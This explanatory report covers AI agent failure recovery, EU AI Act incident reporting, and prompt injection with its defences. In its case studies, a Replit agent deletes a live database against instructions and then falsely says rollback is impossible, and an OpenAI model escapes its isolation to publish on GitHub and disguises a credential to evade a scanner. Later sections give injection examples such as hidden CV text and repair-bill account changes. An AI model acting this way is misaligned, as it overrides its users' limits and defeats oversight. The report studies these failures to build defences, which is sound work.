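Researchers have tested one part of recovery fairly thoroughly, namely how an agent handles an action whose outcome it can't confirm. For example, an agent orders a payment, but the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The bank may have already paid, so trying again could pay the claimant twice. But if the agent assumes the payment succeeded and is wrong, the claimant gets nothing.

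In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 12 simulated business tasks, with and without this fault. Agents using two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On tasks they could do, they recovered correctly from the fault only 46.7 per cent of the time. Simple retrying duplicated an action in 53 per cent of all trials. Two newer commercial models did no better, recovering with simple retrying in about 21 per cent of the cases they could otherwise handle.

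The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software attaches to a request. The receiving service records the label and acts only once, even if the same label arrives twice. In the tests with the commercial models, attaching keys raised recovery to only 33 per cent, because most of the simulated services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made all the services honour the keys, recovery rose to 97 per cent and duplicates disappeared. The result therefore depended much more on the services than on the models. Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) makes the same point about requests still under way. Without a key, an agent cannot safely complete the task by reasoning harder. It can only decline to act, and either pass the matter to a person or report the outcome as uncertain.

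The key must also stay the same when a request is repeated. *RetryBench* (2026) reports that in Li's experiments, 432 repeated requests with the original key produced no duplicates, and that duplicates came from missing or altered keys. An agent's model may word a repeated request differently, so a key calculated from the wording can change. The insurer's software should instead build the key from the claim number and instalment number.

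A system can avoid repeating an action after a crash and still be unable to establish the action's outcome. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately crashed an agent system at chosen moments and kept a separate record of what the target system had done. With all safeguards on, none of 200 crash and replay tests repeated an action, compared with 117 of 200 in each simpler version. Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step in which the system queries the target to find out what it did. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where the crash followed the action, the system could not establish the outcome. In the same situation, the insurer would have paid 100 claimants once each but been unable to close their files.

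The full set of safeguards ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. That could be too slow for a busy website, but hardly for an insurer that makes 40 payments an hour. The safeguards also introduced a new failure. Xu's system did not mark an action as finished without a complete record, so when the record could not be written, 75 of 100 tests ended unresolved.

Faults in the middle of a change are much harder to recover from. When Sah and colleagues interrupted four tasks partway through a series of changes, neither simple retries nor keys ever led to a recovery. Checking the state before retrying worked 26 per cent of the time, and only in one of the four tasks. In the other three, the agent could not see the half-finished state or had no permitted way to repair it.

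All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. Sah and colleagues used simulated services and one fault at a time, and Xu's study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. *UndoBench* left out checkpoints and compensating actions, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service. These tests therefore don't estimate how often the insurer would recover a payment that has already reached the wrong person.

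### What the EU AI Act requires after a failure

The AI Act makes parts of this sequence mandatory for high-risk systems, though the postponed duties do not apply yet. A bank's credit-scoring model would count as high-risk. The claims assistant probably would not, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention the payment of repair bills.

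*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but they can choose another method. Systems that keep learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions.

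Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. If a provider has reason to think that a system breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate, and to inform its distributors and deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

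Serious incidents also require a report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The provider must send it as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or reasonably likely did so. *Article 73* in the European Commission's online text sets these outer limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

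| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from notification to take its own measures. During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to copy the faulty state before a rollback.

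Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft eight weeks late, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the draft, the provider's duties pass to the deployer if the deployer cannot reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours. A bank that buys its credit model from a small supplier should therefore be able to write the report itself.

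These reports go to authorities. Article 73 does not require anyone to notify the people the failure harmed, so the insurer would have to decide to write to the claimants it had underpaid. A useful letter would state what went wrong, what the insurer will pay and by when, and how to object.

### Three failures and what changed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI explained the following week that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

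OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce its flattery, and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback succeeded, but it could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, allow behaviour problems to block a release even when the metrics looked good, and announce smaller updates as well.

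In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while building an application for the investor Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but that rule existed only in the conversation, and the agent had the access it needed to break it. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Anyone recovering from such a failure should therefore check the backups themselves rather than rely on the agent that caused it.

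Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and promised a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. The separation matters more, because it works even when the agent does not follow its instructions.

The third case concerns an OpenAI model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when staff began to use it internally. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that isolated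 it, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the publication, because other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

In another task, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. Its individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, can pause it, and alerts the user.

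Before the restart, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. This is a real test of a recovery measure, and few companies have published one. But OpenAI reports only that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, without giving figures, and concedes that the model might not behave the same way in a replay. OpenAI rated all the missed actions low severity, but one was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so the rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the danger.

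OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Meanwhile, other tests had led to the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in as one reason for more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

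## What prompt injection is and why it persists

Prompt injection is deliberate, unlike a malfunction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types an unwanted instruction into the system, for example in the chat window on a shop's website. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not need to use the system, but puts the instruction in content that it will read later, such as a web page, an email or a document.

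David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a language model to score whether each CV meets the job's requirements. One candidate adds a line of hidden text instructing the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV. If the model follows it, the candidate gets an interview regardless of merit.

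People often confuse prompt injection with other problems, partly because the results can look alike.

| Problem | Who causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A person who writes to the system | A shopper gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can write something the system reads | A line in a repair bill changes the account that the claims assistant pays |
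| Jailbreaking | Usually the user | A user coaxes a chatbot into writing material that its provider forbids |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can alter the data a model learns from or consults | Somebody slips doctored bills into the files used to train a claims model |
| Malfunction | Nobody on purpose | The claims assistant misreads a smudged total |

Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap most, since both can consist of a cleverly worded message from the user. The March 2026 version of the UK government's guidance *AI Insights* describes jailbreaking as an attempt to bypass a model's core ethical constraints and safety mechanisms. An injection may not break any such constraint. For example, approving a CV is harmless in itself, and is wrong here only because the candidate gave the instruction.

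When an attacker tampers with a reference source, planting false information is data poisoning, while planting an instruction is prompt injection.

The insurer's accepted error rate of 2 per cent comes from ordinary claims, so it accounts for malfunctions but not for successful injections, where someone has written a claim to deceive the assistant. An attacker will also choose the most profitable error.

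### How the attack got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was told to translate a sentence containing a command and followed the command instead. Warning the model that the text might contain tricks did not prevent this. The next day, the software developer Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary information, such as a person's name.

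Within days, strangers publicly demonstrated prompt injection on a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They got it to make absurd threats and disclose its instructions.

Attackers can also inject prompts without writing to the system themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that applications had begun to retrieve web pages and documents for the model to use, so an attacker could reach other people's systems by planting text where those systems would find it. The researchers named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications they had built with GPT-4. They found that text on a web page could influence Bing's chatbot even when the person viewing the page could not see it.

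Attackers can leave such text on a public page, send it by email, or trick people into pasting it themselves. They can also hide it in an image. Greshake and colleagues listed the possible results, including stolen data, fraud, distorted summaries and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. Their demonstrations were qualitative and used models from early 2023, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

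In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Developers who make this mistake tend to ignore prompt injection, because they don't much care whether a user can get an embarrassing answer out of somebody else's model.

### The argument that the weakness will remain

The argument for pessimism is that current models receive instructions and data in one stream, learn to tell the two apart only statistically, and face attackers who can keep trying. If all three premises are true, better training can make successful attacks rarer but cannot rule them out.

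The least controversial premise is that the model receives instructions and data in a single stream. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the usual arrangement as F(p‖d), where the model *F* processes the developer's prompt *p* and the untrusted data *d* joined end to end. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) explains that a token ordinarily gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger. The model then combines information from all parts of the text, so the stranger's words enter the same computation that determines whether to call a tool.

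Developers use labels and separators to mark which parts of the input are instructions and which are data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". The model has to learn from examples what the labels mean, and no set of examples covers every way of phrasing an instruction.

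Pant and colleagues try to turn this into a proof. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations are. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even the best guesser is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Only distributions with no overlap allow perfect sorting.

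Instructions and data clearly overlap at the level of single tokens, because words such as "the" and "should" occur in both. But a model also uses context, and by the time it has processed a whole document it might represent the two quite differently. Pant and colleagues assume an overlap, and defend the assumption by pointing out that attacks have worked on all the major models tested so far. This is decent evidence about those models, but it makes the conclusion partly empirical.

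The preprint, by three independent researchers, shows that present models cannot meet a very strict standard, which requires that changing the form of an untrusted text without changing its meaning never alter the model's decisions about tools, refusals or memory. A model that became slightly more cautious when it encountered a strange encoding would fail, even though no attacker would gain anything. The preprint therefore supports the claim that present models cannot offer a guarantee, but it does not establish how often attacks must succeed.

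Attackers can rephrase instructions without limit and automate the search for ones that work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent. It drafts an attack, tests it on a simulation of the agent, studies the agent's reasoning and revises the draft. Outside attackers, however, cannot see that reasoning, so they learn more slowly. Their failures also leave traces, such as rejected tool calls, that an alert deployer can notice. Someone who sent the insurer 100 odd repair bills would probably attract attention, but if the product is widely sold, they could avoid this by practising on their own copy.

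### Ranked instructions, separate channels and the SQL comparison

Developers can train a model to rank the deployer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a document. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed such a ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024, cited in *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, 2026). But the model learns this ranking from examples, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that attackers can still get models to follow planted instructions after training on separators. OpenAI trains its browser agent against the attacks it discovers, but still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

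The best evidence against this pessimism came in July 2026, when Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against its Claude Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The test was also Anthropic's own, and attackers can try things it did not include. Even so, training seems able to push the rate low enough that the lack of a guarantee hardly matters for some uses.

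Another proposed solution is to give the model instructions and data separately. In 2022, Willison wished for a version of GPT-3 that worked this way. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already did, but that it was still vulnerable to commands in the data. By April 2023, Willison thought the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the models of the time.

More recent proposals, such as *ASIDE* (2025), also cited in *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs*, build the separation between instructions and data into the model's architecture. If a word has one embedding as an instruction and another as data, the obvious overlap between single tokens disappears, although the model still has to learn what the difference means. Pant and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover models with fully separate encoders, models designed to block untrusted text from reaching the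 computations that control their actions, or systems in which ordinary software outside the model authorises each action. Such software works with present models, but it only blocks the actions that an injection triggers and leaves the model just as vulnerable to injection.

Perfect separation would not solve the whole problem either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data can still corrupt an agent's actions, for example by supplying a false value for a tool to use, even if the agent follows no outside instruction. In the insurer's case, the false value could be an inflated total on a repair bill. The bill is also itself a request for money, which the claims assistant has to act on while rejecting a line lower down that asks for payment to a different account. Both requests come from the same garage in the same document, so a source label cannot distinguish them.

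Willison's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection once suggested a clean fix, the parameterised query. A programmer gives the database a fixed command with a gap for the user's input, and the database treats whatever fills the gap as a value, not a command. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. Training and labels impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

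David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model he advises them to assume that some risk will remain and to limit what the model can do.

This convincingly explains why today's models lack a clean fix. It is less certain as a forecast, and the post hedges it with phrases such as "very possible" and "a good chance". Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which excess input spills into memory that a computer may then run as code. Containing buffer overflows took roughly three decades of changes to software, hardware and programming languages. By analogy, a future architecture might enforce the separation that present models lack, but an organisation deploying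 an agent this year cannot wait for it.

### How a low success rate adds up

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, regardless of the results of the others, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1 per cent lowers this to about 10 per cent, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has about a 63 per cent chance.

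Real attempts are rarely independent. If half of an agent's tasks are immune to attack and each attempt on the other half has a 2 per cent chance of success, the average is still 1 per cent. But 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task will succeed at least once only 43 per cent of the time, because repeated attempts never succeed against the immune half. If attackers instead use each failure to improve the next attempt, the figure can exceed the 63 per cent expected from independent attempts.

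Published tests fit the first of these patterns. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. For Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with about 3 per cent within 15 if attempts were independent.

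The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. The insurer should ask its provider for results from repeated attempts in a setting like its own, because it cannot work them out from a single-attempt rate.

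Whether a given success rate is tolerable depends on how much harm one success can do. At an average success rate of 1 per cent, a hundred attempts produce one success on average. If each success yields one payment and the payment system enforces the $500 limit, those attempts cost the insurer at most $500 on average. But if one success lets the attacker copy every claimant's medical receipts, 1 per cent is far too high. Willison similarly argues that catching 95 per cent of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security.

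### When an injection does harm

An injected instruction does little damage if the model cannot act on it. Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can send information out. The attacker places an instruction in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows it sends the private data to the attacker. If any one of these conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails.

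The claims assistant would meet all three conditions if it could also send email. It holds claimants' files, it reads whatever they upload, and an email could carry one claimant's documents to another. The insurer needs the uploads, and the assistant needs at least the file it is working on. The third condition is the easiest to remove, for instance by letting the assistant send only fixed messages to the address already on file.

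Outgoing connections are easy to overlook. Willison notes that an agent may be able to send data out by loading an image from a website or offering the user a link to click. He also warns that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. The combination may meet all three conditions even if each tool looks safe by itself.

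The conditions describe data theft, but other harms require fewer of them. An attacker who wants the assistant to pay a false claim needs only untrusted content and a tool that moves money. A misleading summary can cause harm without any tool if somebody believes it. As a broader test, David C suggests considering the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Anthropic likewise observes that a successful attacker can do more when the agent has more tools.

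### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. An attacker could email an employee and obtain sensitive information from the files and messages Copilot could reach, even if the employee never interacted with the email. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and it received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

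The repair took several months. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, called the delay very long for a flaw of this type. He attributed it partly to the problem being new, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the flaw to them.

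Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, nobody had exploited it outside research, and customers did not need to do anything. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of a serious weakness in a widely used product, but not evidence that anyone stole data.

Aim called it the first known attack on an AI agent to require no click, but Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products, with the same three conditions present. Gruss traced the flaw to agents that use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and said that a lasting fix would require either a new design or mandatory controls around every agent. His company sells this kind of protection, but Willison and the NCSC, who sell no such product, give much the same diagnosis.

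In most of the earlier cases Willison collected, vendors responded quickly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. This prevents the theft even if the model still follows the planted instruction. People who assemble an agent from several companies' tools have to find and close those routes themselves.

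## How prompt injection is defended against

An attack can do less harm if the route by which data could leave is closed. Other defences work on the model, or on the text it reads, so that fewer attacks succeed. A deployer needs both kinds, because a filter that stops 99 attacks in 100 does not reduce the damage from the one that gets through, and the insurer's $500 limit in the payment system caps the loss from each payment without stopping any attacks.

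### Making attacks less likely to succeed

Providers begin by training models to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train the model to resist malicious instructions while still completing its legitimate tasks. Those tasks matter because a model that ignored every request in a document would be immune to injection but useless to the insurer. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

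Deployers can also mark untrusted text, a technique that Microsoft calls spotlighting and recommends in its security guidance for AI applications. In a simple version, the insurer's software puts a marker before and after each uploaded bill, and the instructions tell the assistant to treat the text between them as data. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can type it into the bill, so that the rest of the text seems to come from the insurer. The software can prevent this by choosing a new random marker for every file, or by inserting a special character between all the words of the bill. Spotlighting costs deployers little and requires no retraining, but it still depends on the model following the instruction to treat marked text as data.

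An input classifier is a separate program, often another AI model, that inspects text before the agent reads it and blocks or flags suspected attacks. Microsoft's version is Prompt Shields. An attacker then has to fool the classifier as well as the agent, but the classifier can make mistakes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a furniture shop's chatbot with a filter that rejects questions on other topics. An attacker puts a furniture question and an unrelated request into one message. The filter has to accept or reject the whole message, so it may let both through.

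Classifiers also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims contain an injection, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the honest claims. It would flag nine attacks and about 100 honest claims, so only one flag in 12 would be an attack. At eight minutes a file, checking the flags would take the reviewers more than 14 hours a month. Microsoft also suggests rejecting inputs with known injection patterns, such as "command-like structures", but ordinary repair bills often contain these too, such as "pay within 14 days".

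Good safeguards can matter more than a better model. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The original safeguards only reduced this to 7.6 per cent, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 13.8, 10.7 and 2.0 per cent, so the older model with the improved safeguards did better than the newer model without them. Anthropic improved the classifiers and the mechanisms that intervene when a classifier detects something, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

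Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, so blocking most attacks in a fixed set is weak evidence that a defence will hold.

### Attack rates published in 2026

Laboratories publish attack rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives some of the main results for indirect injection. GPT-5.6 Sol is the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

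| Model | Test | Attempts and safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, with GPT-Red as attacker | Average per attack | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Average per attack | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan: coding, tools, computer use | 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks, built with Gray Swan: coding, tools, computer use | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
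| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 attempt | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |

Results for different models are safest to compare when they come from the same test. In OpenAI's own test, attacks succeeded about 18 times less often against Astra than against Sol. In Gray Swan's test, which OpenAI reports in the same card, they succeeded only about three times less often. Gray Swan's figures cover 15 attempts instead of one, but this does not explain the gap. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 2.1 per cent for Sol and 0.6 per cent for Astra, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. A more likely reason is that OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach in both the training and its own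 test. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI, so they are a better guide to attacks that OpenAI did not anticipate. OpenAI also specifies safeguards only for Astra in that test, and some of the improvement may be due to them.

Astra's 8.5 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent come from different sets of attacks, so they cannot be compared directly. Opus 5's test covered 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI testing institutes, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Sol was in both tests, with 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's and 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's, so OpenAI's set was probably harder. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was nearly a third. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to hijack, but the proportions might change with other attacks. In the chart that Schneier on Security quotes, the most resistant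 model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5 per cent.

Comparisons over time are harder still, because laboratories replace their tests. Anthropic retired a benchmark on which its models had come close to a perfect score, and OpenAI dropped two older tests for the same reason. Even results from similar-looking settings can mislead. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed on 7.03 per cent of single attempts at coding. The newer model is unlikely to be so much weaker, so its test was probably harder.

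A low average attack success rate can also hide a model's weakness to a particular kind of attack. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. It revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. Astra never followed the instructions. Sol followed them 52 per cent of the time, although GPT-Red's attacks had succeeded against it less than 4 per cent of the time on average.

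Outside the system cards, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists five models with rates from 10.7 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are useful for ranking the five models but should not be compared with the 15-attempt figures. A deployer's probability of suffering a breach also depends on how often it is attacked and what its agent can do, so none of the published percentages measures that probability.

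### Limiting what a successful attack can do

In the test with 200 attempts, a persistent attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 more than half the time, even with safeguards on. The remaining defences assume that some attacks will succeed. The simplest is least privilege, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre applies to how long access lasts as well as how much is granted. In advice republished by New Business, it recommends using temporary credentials where possible and revoking extra access once a task is complete.

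Access to a tool can still let an agent do more than its task permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that it can continue its work. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. The insurer could give the claims assistant a credential that only allows payments of up to $500, against an open claim, to the account on file.

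OpenAI distinguishes these enforced limits from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends passing a doubtful action to a person. It warns deployers never to rely on an advisory check alone to prevent an action that must not happen automatically. Its workplace tests illustrate the difference, although they used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, not injections specifically. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra. A payment system that refused any transaction without approval would stop the rest, unless somebody approved one by mistake.

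Isolation means running an agent where it can reach only what it needs. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault, but a file in the project tells the agent to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The agent may obey, but if it works in a separate copy of the project and can only propose changes, the result is wasted time and a bad proposal, with no change to the live product.

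Controls on data flow restrict where information can go. They are needed even when outgoing email requires approval, because an agent that has read a sensitive file may be able to disclose it by another permitted route. A deployer can limit what the agent reads and which addresses its software can contact. A finer method is to label each piece of data by origin and sensitivity and have ordinary software check the labels before any tool runs. PYMNTS mentions Microsoft's FIDES, which takes this approach.

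### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They propose narrower agents, designed so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger an action with serious side effects, and describe six ways to do this.

An *action-selector* agent responds to a request by choosing from a fixed list of actions, and never receives the results. For example, a shop's chatbot might send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password page. Text planted in the order cannot affect the model because the model never reads the order. However, the agent cannot do anything its developers did not foresee, or use one result to choose the next step.

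A less restrictive design, *plan-then-execute*, has the agent fix its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step, but it can change the contents of the email. The agent also cannot change its plan when it learns something new. Harmless-looking steps can still do damage. For example, an assistant that plans only to search for and move files could move confidential ones to a public drive.

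In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. Another program or model then combines the answers. A malicious file can cause its own misclassification but cannot affect how the system reads the others. However, a model that sees only one file at a time cannot detect contradictions between files, such as two garages billing for the same repair.

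Willison proposed the more general *dual LLM* pattern in 2023. One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. It can have that text sent to a second model, which has no tools. The second model's answer must either fit a fixed format or go into a labelled container that the first model can pass on but not open. Ordinary software inserts the contents when it calls the tool. This suits many everyday tasks, including email, but the first model has to plan without seeing some of the information, and the contents may still be hostile. If the second model drafts a reply to an attacker's email, it could hide private information in the reply as invisible characters.

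These designs offer little protection against a hostile user. *Context minimisation* addresses this by removing the user's message once it is no longer needed. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the message, and writes its answer from the query results alone. The answer therefore can't reflect anything the query left out, including legitimate details.

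The sixth pattern, *code-then-execute*, replaces the plan with a computer program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application and discuss the drawbacks of each design, but they reason about usefulness and security rather than measure them. A deployer who uses a pattern can make a firm claim about which actions an attacker cannot trigger. Each deployer would still have to test whether the narrower agent does its job well enough.

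### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), puts code-then-execute into practice. For the request to send today's schedule to the boss, it would work as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program. The program fetches the calendar, has the entries put into a readable form and emails the result to the boss's address.
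2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The planning model does not see the calendar.
3. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it calls a second model that has no tools. The second model's output becomes a value in the program.
4. The software keeps a record of where each value came from and who may receive it. Values made from other values inherit their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares this record with the deployer's rules. If private calendar entries were about to go to someone who may not see them, it would block the email or ask the user.

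A planted calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add a second email, because the system writes the program before reading the entry. The records add protection that a fixed plan lacks, because the software could detect that an address came from an untrusted document and refuse to send anything private to it. As in plan-then-execute, the attacker can still alter the text the boss receives.

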